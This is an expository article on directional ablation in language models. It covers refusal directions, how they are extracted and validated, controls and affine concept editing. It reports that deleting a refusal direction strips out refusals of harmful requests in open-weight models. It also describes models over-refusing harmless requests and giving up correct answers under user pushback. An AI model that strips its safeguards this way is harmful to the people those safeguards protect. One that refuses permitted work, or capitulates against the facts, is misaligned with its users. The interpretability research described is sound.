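# Deleting a behaviour from a language model with one direction: general directions, condition-specific directions and the effect of layer

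## Directions in activation space and what it means to delete one

Deleting a direction, which many papers call directional ablation, is a technique for studying large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them in many steps and turns the result back into text. Researchers look for a pattern in the numbers that goes with a behaviour, such as refusing a request. They then remove the pattern while the model runs and check whether the behaviour weakens.

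The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which examines what happens inside a model as well as what comes out of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field exists because people design the training procedure but do not specify what a model learns from it. For deletion, the open question is how general a direction is. A direction computed from a broad mix of refused requests may differ from one computed only from refused programming questions, and either may work well at one layer and poorly at another.

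### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Among the chat models often used in experiments on refusal, Gemma 2B has 18 layers, Llama-3 8B has 32 and Qwen 72B has 80 (the number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters). At every layer, each token has its own list of numbers, called its activation. One can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, which means hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

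Each layer adds to the activation it receives instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running activation at each token the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's starting list plus the sum of everything that earlier layers have added. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update for the token at position $i$ in layer $l$ as

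$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

Attn stands for attention, the component that copies information from one token to another. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one token at a time. The subscript $1{:}i$ means that a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again.

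Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever a layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by reading a piece of information and adding its negative. A researcher who deletes a direction also cancels information, but does so by intervening from outside the model.

### The tokens just before the answer

Software wraps each request to a chat model in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that open the user's turn, close it and open the assistant's turn. Since attention reaches only backwards, only those of these markers that come after the request can contain information about it. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the place where information from the request comes together before the answer starts.

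These closing tokens are convenient because they are the same for every request, so any difference in their activations between two prompts comes from what preceded them. The model also generates the first word of its answer from the very last one. Chat models open their refusals in a few stock ways ("I cannot", "I'm sorry"), so much of the difference between refusing and answering has to be present by that point. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, treat the token immediately before the response as the model's "decision state". But when Arditi and colleagues searched the closing tokens of 13 models for refusal directions, the most effective direction came from the last token in nine models and from an earlier one in four.

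The same prompts can yield something closer to a direction for harm or something closer to a direction for refusing, depending on which token the activations are taken from. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the template. They located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered, and then looked at where the mismatched cases fell. At the end of the request, harmless requests that the model refused tended to lie near the other harmless requests, but at the end of the template they lay nearer the refused harmful requests.

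### The linear representation hypothesis

The search for a direction rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its appeal to a 2013 finding about word representations. Subtracting the numbers for "queen" from those for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as though the space had a direction for gender. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a recent formulation: at a given layer, an activation is approximately

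$$x = b + \sum_j \alpha_j v_j,$$

where $b$ is the same for every input, the $v_j$ are nearly perpendicular directions of length one, and $\alpha_j$ is the amount of direction $j$ in this activation. If that holds, a researcher can measure a concept by computing how far an activation extends along its direction, and can change the amount by adding or subtracting.

The idea that language models represent concepts as directions remains a hypothesis. Its strongest form, that all concepts are directions, is false, because experiments on several language models have found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles, which no single direction captures. The weaker form, that some concepts are directions, has plenty of support (film-review sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, truthfulness) but is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can exclude any concept that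 fails. Lee and colleagues want each claim to specify the model, the location in the model, the concept and the set of test inputs.

One of their examples shows how much the definition of a concept matters, even for a concept much more precise than refusal, such as the colour of a stone in the board game Othello. Researchers had trained a small model on sequences of Othello moves and tried to read the board from its activations with a linear predictor. The predictor was 62 to 75 percent accurate at telling black stones from white, but 99 percent accurate at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's.

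### Finding a direction, deleting it and steering with it

The usual way to find a direction is the difference in means. Take a set $A$ of prompts that show the behaviour and a set $B$ of prompts that do not, the contrast set. Run the model on all of them, record the activation $x(p)$ for each prompt $p$ at one chosen layer and token, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p \in A} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} x(p), \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

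Dividing $r$ by its length gives a direction $\hat{r}$ of length one. The sets can be small; Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts in each, and Joad and colleagues used 32. Differences that vary randomly from prompt to prompt, such as length, mostly cancel in the averages, but systematic differences between the two sets remain, including any the researcher did not intend.

Deletion removes an activation's component along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

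$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}.$$

The dot product $\hat{r} \cdot x$ is the size of the component of $x$ along $\hat{r}$. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, $x = (2, 1)$, and the direction were $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$. The component's size is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, and subtracting $2\hat{r}$ from $x$ gives $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $\hat{r}$.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

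$$x' = x + \alpha\,\hat{r}.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. When Arditi and colleagues added their refusal direction to the activations of Gemma 7B, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, giving as its reason that yoga could be dangerous. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, whereas deletion subtracts each activation's component along the direction, which is zero if the activation is already perpendicular to it. Steering with a direction and deleting it can therefore have different effects, so a result for one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

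Researchers delete directions mainly to find out whether a representation causes a behaviour. If a predictor can read a concept from an activation, that is weak evidence that the concept affects behaviour, because later layers may not use it. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish between a model forming a representation and using it, and only an intervention tests whether the model uses it. If refusals fall when a researcher deletes one direction but hardly change when the researcher deletes a random one, the first direction affects refusal. If deleting a direction has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have another way to produce the same output. Joad and colleagues present their interventions as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, without claiming that it mediates refusal.

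Researchers also delete directions for practical reasons. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, used deletion to correct unwanted refusals. Llama-2 7B had refused to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room, treating the question as if it were about violence. After the deletion, its answer was to look for the light switch. The same operation can also weaken safeguards in models whose weights are public.

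### Refusal, the most studied case

More of this work has studied refusal than any other behaviour, partly because stock phrases make refusals easy to count and partly because Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in all 13 models they tested. However, the word "refusal" has several meanings.

Developers intend a model to refuse harmful requests, but it may also refuse harmless ones, often because their wording resembles something harmful. This is called false refusal, or over-refusal. In the standard example from Wang and colleagues, a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program.

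Models also decline some requests that raise no question of harm. Some of these requests lack the information needed for an answer. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests models that answer from supplied documents, includes questions about who runs a company when the documents describe only its products, and about why the company's Mars division failed when it has no such division. Other requests exceed what the model can do, for instance because it lacks a tool or because the question assumes it has a body. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies refusals by the reasons models give, and separates such claims of incapacity from appeals to rules and safety policies.

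All of these can begin with "I'm sorry, but I can't". A count based on phrases, such as the one Arditi and colleagues used for their refusal score, would not distinguish an apology for a missing document from a refusal on safety grounds. Whether the model also processes the two in the same way is an empirical question. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) argues that the processing is partly shared, with a common commitment to refuse that then takes a different form for each type.

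The choice of contrast set also makes it unclear what the direction represents. In most experiments $A$ contains harmful requests and $B$ harmless ones, so the two sets differ in subject matter and harmfulness as well as in whether the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might instead represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name.

### Which prompts, which layer, and where to delete

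Anyone who deletes a direction has to choose which prompts to compute it from, which layer to take it from, and at which layers and on which prompts to remove it. Published studies differ in all three choices, and these differences explain some of their apparent disagreements.

Directions can differ in the prompts used to compute them. Suppose a model falsely refuses 100 harmless requests: 80 household questions about killing lights or engines, 15 figures of speech such as making someone explode with laughter, and 5 programming questions about killing a process. A global direction is computed from one general set without regard to subgroups, here by subtracting the activations for the contrast set from those for all 100 requests. A pooled direction is a global direction computed from equal numbers of requests from each of the three groups. A condition-specific direction uses only prompts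 that meet some condition, such as the programming questions.

The arithmetic connects them. If every group shares one contrast set, the global difference in means is a weighted average of the differences for the separate groups,

$$r_{\text{global}} = \sum_g w_g\, r_g,$$

where $w_g$ is the share of the prompts that come from group $g$. In the example the programming questions have a weight of 0.05 in the global direction, a third in the pooled one and 1 in their own. A global direction that fails on programming questions may only reflect how few of them went into it.

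The contrast set needs to be chosen just as carefully. If the average for everyday requests is subtracted from the average for the refused programming questions, much of the difference will reflect the topic of programming. Most of that cancels if the contrast set instead contains programming questions that also mention killing a process but that the model answers. Joad and colleagues built directions from 11 sets of prompts, ten of which shared one pool of benign requests, so that differences among those ten directions come from the prompts the model should decline. They also built a pooled direction by drawing on all 11 sets in turn.

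The extraction layer is the layer whose activations go into the averages. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, so a single pair of prompt sets yields 160 candidate directions. Researchers need a rule for picking one, and the best candidate can depend on how it will be used. For this model, Joad and colleagues took a direction from layer 12 for deletion and one from layer 16 for steering.

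The deletion layers are the layers where the researcher removes the direction while the model runs, and they can include layers other than the extraction layer. Arditi and colleagues deleted their direction at every layer and every token, but when steering they added it only at the extraction layer. If deleting a direction at every layer has an effect, that shows little about which layer mattered.

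What a result shows depends on the test prompts. After deleting the programming direction, researchers can ask more programming questions to test whether the deletion works on the kind of prompt the direction came from. Household questions about killing the lights test whether the effect transfers. Harmful requests test whether the deletion also removes refusals that the developers wanted to keep, which can happen even when it works well on programming questions.

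## Building one direction from a general set of prompts

The standard procedure for building a refusal direction comes from a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues. Earlier researchers had already used the difference in means for concepts such as truth and sentiment. Arditi and colleagues added a search over layers and tokens in which they tested whether each candidate direction changed the model's behaviour. Later studies of refusal have copied the procedure with small changes.

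### From 256 prompts to one direction

The harmful instructions came from public collections that researchers use to test safeguards, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests such as describing two benefits of going to college. Each class had 128 training prompts for computing the averages and 32 validation prompts for choosing among the resulting directions. The harmful validation prompts came from a different collection than the training ones, so a direction was less likely to be chosen because of a quirk in the training collections.

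Arditi and colleagues computed the difference in means at every layer and at every template token after the request. Generating full answers to test each of these candidates would have been slow, so they used a shortcut. Each model opens its refusals with one of a few tokens (for Gemma it is "I", from "I cannot"). They added up the probabilities of those tokens at the start of the answer, called the sum $P$, and scored refusal as

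$$m = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The score is zero when $P$ is one half and positive when the model is more likely than not to open with a refusal token. Each candidate then went through three tests on the validation prompts:

1. Deleting the candidate should lower refusal. The researchers deleted it at every layer while the model read the harmful prompts, and averaged $m$.
2. Adding the candidate should induce refusal. They added the difference vector at its extraction layer while the model read the harmless prompts, and required an average $m$ above 0.
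3. Harmless answers should barely change. They deleted the candidate while the model read the harmless prompts and compared its probabilities for the next token with the original ones. The average KL divergence, which is 0 for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ, had to stay below 0.1.

They also excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers. A direction that close to the output may only represent the word "I", and deleting it would keep the model from writing that word without affecting anything more general. They chose the remaining candidate with the lowest score on the deletion test.

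The selected layers ranged from about a quarter of the way through the model (Llama-2 70B) to more than three quarters (Qwen 72B). Some of the selected directions passed the tests easily. After deletion, Gemma 2B had an average score of −14.4, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a million. Others barely passed. Llama-3 70B scored 0.126 on the addition test, a probability of about 53 percent, and two models had KL divergences above 0.09, against a limit of 0.1. With slightly stricter thresholds, the same search would have returned a different direction for these models, or none.

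Some later papers keep the difference in means but change the search. *COSMIC* (2025) computes candidates at every layer from the last five template tokens and selects among them by its own method. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 prompts per class and takes directions at three fixed depths. Other work drops the difference in means and finds directions by gradient descent. Selection by intervention has also become a standard. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports behaviour instead of mechanism mainly because its internal predictor of refusal fitted the labels but had not passed an intervention test.

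### Necessary and sufficient

Arditi and colleagues tested each selected direction on prompts not used to build or choose it: 100 harmful instructions in ten categories and 100 harmless requests. The 13 chat models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, they refused nearly all the harmful instructions and hardly any of the harmless requests. Deleting the direction lowered the refusal rate across the models. In Llama-3 8B, the rate fell from 95 percent to 1 percent, as measured by counting stock refusal phrases, a method that misjudges some answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

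The researchers therefore call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, though both claims are weaker than they would be in logic. They call it necessary because a model prevented from representing it stops refusing, and sufficient because adding it makes the model refuse a request it would otherwise answer.

Deleting a direction also removes part of every other direction that is not perpendicular to it. If the model relies on a direction $\hat{u}$ whose cosine similarity with the deleted one is $c$, deletion removes a share $c^2$ of an activation that lies along $\hat{u}$. At a cosine similarity of 0.9 that is 81 percent, so many neighbouring directions could look necessary. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that deleting a direction for output language made a small Qwen model that was writing Chinese shift towards English. For a related reason, the study treats this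 as evidence that the direction contributes to the choice of language, but does not conclude that it is strictly necessary.

The claim of sufficiency is also limited. Adding the direction leaves the rest of the activation in place, so the direction may produce a refusal only in combination with whatever else the model has computed about the request. The selection procedure had already required both effects on the validation prompts, so the final test mainly shows that they carry over to new ones. Arditi and colleagues describe the paper as more of an "existence proof" than a study of how best to extract such a direction.

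The researchers deleted the direction at every layer, because later layers could otherwise write it back, but they added it at only one layer. The results are therefore evidence that the behaviour requires the direction somewhere in the model, and that adding it at one layer is enough to produce the behaviour.

In Arditi and colleagues' comparison, subtracting the difference vector at one layer weakened refusal about as well as deletion but did more damage to harmless text. They measured Llama-3 8B's cross-entropy loss on its own earlier answers to harmless requests, where lower is better. The loss was 0.195 without intervention, 0.213 after deletion and 0.441 after subtraction. Harmless activations have little of the component to begin with, so subtracting a fixed amount moves them to values the model does not normally produce.

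### What a general set mixes together

The linear representation hypothesis makes it possible to write out what a difference in means contains. If activations are sums of concept directions, then

$$r = \sum_j \big(\bar{\alpha}_j^{A} - \bar{\alpha}_j^{B}\big)\, v_j,$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_j^{A}$ is the average amount of concept $j$ in the prompts that show the behaviour and $\bar{\alpha}_j^{B}$ the average in the contrast set. A concept drops out only if its average is the same in both. Take a set of falsely refused questions about killing a Python process and a contrast set of recipe requests. The resulting direction would combine refusal with programming, a violent verb and the difference between a question and an instruction.

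Drawing prompts from many topics limits the influence of each topic on the direction, because each makes up only a small share of the average. But it doesn't remove features common to a whole class of prompts. For example, harmful instructions concern crime and injury more often than everyday requests do, however many collections they come from.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured how much an unbalanced training set can weaken a steering vector. For ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, the researchers built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 percent of its examples from a single group of topics. They made a vector for each concept by subtracting the overall average activation. With the skewed set, the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector's cosine similarity with the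 direction of the dominant topic reached 0.849, which means that direction accounted for about 72 percent of the vector's squared length. When the researchers used their topic labels to remove that part, the score recovered to 0.583, so the vector still contained the concept.

### Matched and unmatched prompts

The obvious remedy is to use pairs of prompts that differ only in the property being studied. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, did this for three reasons a model might withhold an answer: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful. In one pair for ambiguity, the first prompt asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out and the second asks when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out. In a pair for missing knowledge, one prompt asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the other asks who wrote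 a novel that does not exist. The researchers computed directions from 64 such pairs for each reason and, for comparison, from equally large sets whose two halves came from separate sources.

They then steered Qwen3-4B with each direction and tested it on 128 further pairs for each reason. The directions from matched pairs had larger effects for all three reasons, both when added and when subtracted. All the directions had length one and were compared at the same steering strengths, so the larger effects came from where the directions pointed.

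However, the test favoured the matched directions, because the test pairs came from the same sources and generating procedure as the matched training pairs. Itai and colleagues did not try other kinds of prompts. Their pairs also control wording better than topic. To turn a harmful request into a harmless one, they replaced both the action and its object, for instance with drafting a weekly meal plan, so the topic changed along with the harmfulness. The experiment also used steering, so it does not show how the directions would compare when used for deletion.

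However, *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) found that directions from unmatched prompt sets weakened refusal in a small Qwen model, while directions from topic-matched sets did not. One possible reason is that matching shrinks the difference between the two sets' averages more than it shrinks the random variation between prompts, so a matched direction may need more prompts to be equally precise. An unmatched direction can be more stable simply because a difference in topic is large and easy to estimate.

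### Labels from the prompt or from the response

Researchers also have to decide how to assign prompts to the two sets. Arditi and colleagues labelled a training prompt harmful if it came from a collection of harmful prompts. They used the model's behaviour only to filter the validation and test prompts, dropping harmful instructions with a refusal score below 0 and harmless ones with a score above 0.

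If a model refuses nearly everything harmful and answers nearly everything harmless, labelling prompts by harm and labelling them by refusal produce almost the same sets, and no amount of data from those sets can separate a direction for harm from one for refusal. An experiment by Arditi and colleagues suggests that their refusal direction at least partly represents harm. They examined base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat models. The refusal direction from the chat version was already strongly present in the base model's activations for harmful prompts and weak for harmless ones. Base models do not refuse harmful requests, so the direction does not represent a decision to refuse in them. The researchers infer that safety training reuses an existing representation.

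Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. To separate the two directions, researchers need prompts where the type of request doesn't determine whether the model refuses. For example, they can compare harmless requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers.

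Labelling prompts by the model's response makes it possible to build a direction even for behaviours that no type of prompt reliably triggers. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave Llama-3.3 70B 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. A panel of AI models judged that 42 of the responses were requests for clarification rather than answers. The prompts for those 42 responses formed one set, and the other 58 prompts formed the contrast set.

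The two sets still differed as prompts. Jalal-Kamali trained a linear predictor on the activations of a much smaller model, Llama-3.2 1B, which had not written any of the responses. The predictor identified the prompts that had led the large model to ask for clarification with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5. This is probably because those requests were more ambiguous, which the activations of any competent model would reflect. The same kind of predictor reached 0.87 on the large model's own activations. Much of what looked like a representation of the coming response was therefore available from the prompt alone.

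Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, combined labels from the response with close matching. They studied capitulation: a model answers a trivia question correctly, the user objects, and the model switches to a wrong answer. The same question can end either way depending on how the user objects. For each question $q$ in the set $Q$ that produced both outcomes, they subtracted the average activation when the model held firm from the average when it gave in, and then averaged over questions:

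$$r = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\big(\bar{x}_q^{\text{gave in}} - \bar{x}_q^{\text{held firm}}\big).$$

Matching pairs by question cancels the content of the question but not the wording of the objection. The users in the experiment expressed plain doubt, claimed authority, appealed to emotion or cited other people, and each question was used once with each type of objection. As a result, none of the 1,499 matched pairs had the same type of objection on both sides. To see how much this mattered, Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction within each type, without matching the questions. All 46 cosine similarities between these directions were positive, but some were as low as 0.1, so the design had not fully removed the influence of wording.

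### Random and competing directions

A behaviour may weaken after a deletion because of the direction deleted or because intervening at every layer disturbs the model. The usual check is to delete a random direction as well. Jalal-Kamali split the 100 prompts into halves, built a direction from one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves and repeated the test. In the first test, requests for clarification fell from 21 of 50 responses to 9 with the built direction and to 19 with a random one. In the second, they fell from 23 of 50 to 5 with the built direction and stayed at 23 with a random one. The random deletions changed the wording of 42 of the 50 responses in the first test and 44 in the second, so they affected the model's output but had little effect on how often it asked for clarification.

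Deleting random directions as a control sometimes overturns a result. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) studied whether models notice that someone else has written the opening of their answer. Qwen3-14B claimed its answers as its own 83.9 percent of the time in the control condition and 42.1 percent of the time when the opening had been inserted. Deleting the refusal direction closed this gap almost entirely, but so did deleting random directions. Deleting the refusal direction brought both rates to about 74 percent, while deleting random directions left the rate in the control condition near 85 percent and raised the other to 88. Without the random directions, a researcher who looked only at the gap would have wrongly concluded that closing it was specific to the refusal direction.

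Steering effects also need to be compared with those of a random vector of the same length. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, adding a harm direction appeared to reverse 23 percent of Llama-3.1 8B's moral judgements. When the researchers repeated the test with vectors of matched length and a random control, the harm direction reversed none, and they withdrew the causal claim for that model. *Steering the Language Axis* found a much clearer effect on output language. Steering towards English reduced the share of Chinese characters to 0.001, while a random vector of the same length left it at 0.866.

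A random direction is a weak baseline, however. In a space with $d$ dimensions, its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For Qwen3-4B, where $d$ is 2,560, that is 0.02, which matches what Itai and colleagues measured. Deleting a random direction therefore removes very little of anything the model uses. But deleting a direction computed from real prompts may remove a good deal of information about topic or format, which may account for some of the effect.

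*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) therefore argues for comparing a learned vector with a competing one. If both come from similar instructions, the comparison controls for everything the instructions have in common, which a comparison with a random vector cannot do. For the refused programming questions, a suitable competitor would be the difference between two groups of programming questions that the model answers.

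### Separate halves and held-out prompts

A direction may also depend on the particular prompts in the sample. The difference-in-means directions from Jalal-Kamali's two halves, separate sets of 50 prompts, had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Directions fitted by ridge regression, which finds the best linear predictor while penalising large weights, had a similarity of only 0.29, yet they separated the two kinds of response about as well on new prompts. Good prediction therefore does not guarantee a stable direction, and with samples this small the difference in means was the safer choice. Comparing the halves cannot reveal a confound present in both, for example if ambiguous requests are more likely to prompt a clarifying question.

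Testing a direction on the prompts used to build it is most misleading when there are many more dimensions than examples. Aamir and Bin Adil's earlier paper, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), describes a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, in a model whose activations have 1,536 dimensions. They measured how well a direction separated the two outcomes by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen conversation in which the model gave in scores higher than one in which it held firm. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On the conversations used to build it, the direction reached 0.81, and directions from every layer reached at least 0.7. On questions left out of the calculation, the AUC was 0.53. With so many dimensions, a difference in means can separate almost any labelling of its own training examples.

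Aamir and Bin Adil left out whole questions because conversations about the same question share most of their text, so leaving out only one conversation would keep its near-copies in the training set. They also shuffled the labels within each question and repeated the entire procedure to see what score meaningless labels would produce. Finally, they tested the procedure on a difference that had to be present, between prompts with and without an objection. It separated these prompts perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, so the failure to find a good capitulation direction was not a fault of the method.

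### A rejected direction as a negative control

The later capitulation study applied these checks to eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before collecting data, Aamir and Bin Adil had decided to accept only directions with an AUC on left-out questions of at least 0.70 and clearly above the level for shuffled labels. Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters passed. They then deleted two accepted directions and one failed direction at every layer. If deleting the failed direction had changed behaviour, that would have cast doubt on the intervention itself. They tested on questions they had not used to build the directions and counted only those for which the model's first answer was correct both with and without the deletion.

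| Model | AUC on left-out questions | Change in rate of giving in | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 (accepted) | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.710 (accepted) | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 (rejected) | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |

In Qwen 7B the rate fell from 17.8 to 13.0 percent, so about three quarters of the behaviour remained. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how far a direction exceeds the threshold predicts whether deleting it has any effect. The rejected direction had outperformed its shuffled-label control, so a researcher who relied on statistical significance alone would have reported it as a discovery.

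Three models are little evidence for such a rule, and the negative control is weak. The interval for Qwen 1.5B includes −4.8, so the effect there could be as large as the one in Qwen 7B. The rejected direction also comes from this smaller model, so the result doesn't show how Qwen 7B would respond to the deletion of an irrelevant direction. Llama 8B provides a more informative null result because its interval rules out a reduction of that size, but about 13 percent of its responses degenerated into repetition, with and without the deletion.

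Details unrelated to the directions can also distort small effects. Running the same model at lower numerical precision changed roughly one label in ten, so Aamir and Bin Adil ran everything at full precision. They also used the same software on both sides of each deletion test, because their two programs for running the models often continued the same text differently.

### Side effects on other tasks

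A behaviour can also weaken because the model has become worse at everything. The third selection test only partly guards against this, because it measures one token of the answer to each of 32 harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues therefore gave models without their refusal directions standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Scores fell by less than 1 percent on average, and most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The exceptions included Qwen 7B, which dropped from 48.1 to 41.8 percent on a set of school mathematics problems.

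Scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B replied that no evidence shows they are, while the version without the direction offered reasons for a cover-up. The original reply was a correction and not a refusal, so deleting the direction had also affected the model's readiness to dispute a false premise.

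## Deleting a direction across all prompts or within each group

Algebra is enough to work out how deleting a direction changes a model's activations, but finding out whether it changes what the model does takes experiments. The algebra shows why plain deletion sometimes ruins a model's text, and why deleting a direction across all prompts can leave a behaviour easy to detect within each group of them.

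### Where projection moves an activation

Deletion, $x' = x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r}$, is an orthogonal projection. It is the smallest change that sets the component along $\hat{r}$ to zero, because it moves the activation only along $\hat{r}$.

Averages follow the same formula as single activations. Let $\mu_A$ be the average activation on the prompts that show the behaviour and $\mu_B$ the average on the contrast set, so that $r = \mu_A - \mu_B$. After deletion, the difference between the averages is

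$$\mu_A' - \mu_B' = r - (\hat{r}\cdot r)\,\hat{r} = 0,$$

because $r$ lies entirely along $\hat{r}$. At the extraction layer, deleting a difference in means therefore gives the two sets the same average. At other layers the difference may point elsewhere, and the guarantee does not apply.

Deletion gives both sets the same average, but that average may be unusual for the model. Suppose the behaviour average is $(4, 3)$ and the contrast average is $(2, 3)$. The difference is $(2, 0)$, so the direction is $(1, 0)$ and deletion sets the first number to zero. Both averages become $(0, 3)$. The averages were only 2 apart, but deletion moved the behaviour average by 4 and the contrast average by 2. If a first number near 0 is rare in normal use, the later layers receive unusual input on every prompt, including those that never showed the behaviour.

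Deleting a direction sets its component to zero, which is a natural target only if the contrast prompts already have almost none of that component. This was roughly true of harmless prompts in the chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied, which may be why plain deletion harmed the models' performance on harmless text so little.

### Putting the contrast average back

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that researchers have treated zero as the absence of a behaviour without justifying it. Typical activations are often far from zero, and most behaviours are usually present to some degree. They propose measuring the component from a reference point rather than from zero. The amount of refusal is then an affine function of the activation, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

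With the contrast average as the reference point, deletion becomes

$$x' = x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r} + (\hat{r}\cdot \mu_B)\,\hat{r}.$$

The last term is the offset. In the example it equals $(2, 0)$, so both averages end up at $(2, 3)$ and the contrast set's average does not change. Individual contrast activations still move. One with a first number of 1.5 goes up by 0.5, and one with 2.5 goes down by 0.5, so the set loses its variation along the direction.

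Marshall and colleagues add a further term, $\alpha r$, to set the behaviour to a chosen level, and call the whole operation affine concept editing. It replaces each activation's existing amount of the component with the contrast set's average at $\alpha = 0$ and the behaviour set's average at $\alpha = 1$. In the example, the first number becomes 2 or 4. Ordinary steering leaves the existing component in place, so the result depends on how much of it the prompt already produced.

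They tested the method on ten models, editing every token at a single layer near the middle of the model and using Llama-3 70B to judge whether each response was a refusal. With ordinary steering, no single strength made Llama-3 8B treat harmful and harmless requests alike across the range. With affine editing, whether the model refused depended much more consistently on the setting $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, it declined to list five things to consider before changing career, on the grounds that it could not give personal advice. Control was still imperfect. Settings slightly outside the range from 0 to 1 worked best, so the two averages do not mark exactly where the model answers and where it refuses.

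The offset mattered most in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that carries a running summary from token to token instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. After plain deletion, the model produced strings of digits, punctuation and word fragments, but with the offset it wrote coherent sentences. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that plain deletion was a far stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. This would happen if the model's ordinary activations have a large component along the direction, because deletion removes that component from every token.

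This evidence comes from one model and does not show how far the contrast average has to be from zero before the text breaks down. *Centered Ablation* (2026), a study of deletion at the last layer, makes a similar criticism, that the offset has a geometric motivation but no criterion for which models need it. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, includes plain deletion and the affine version as separate options.

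### What a linear predictor can still read

Plain deletion and deletion with an offset both give the two sets the same average. Equal averages are necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear predictor from detecting the concept.

A linear predictor multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. If 60 percent of the prompts in a collection show a behaviour, the best guess without looking at the activations is to give every prompt a probability of 60 percent. The activations linearly guard the behaviour if no linear predictor can improve on the best constant guess. The definition covers every convex measure of error, including squared error and the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers.

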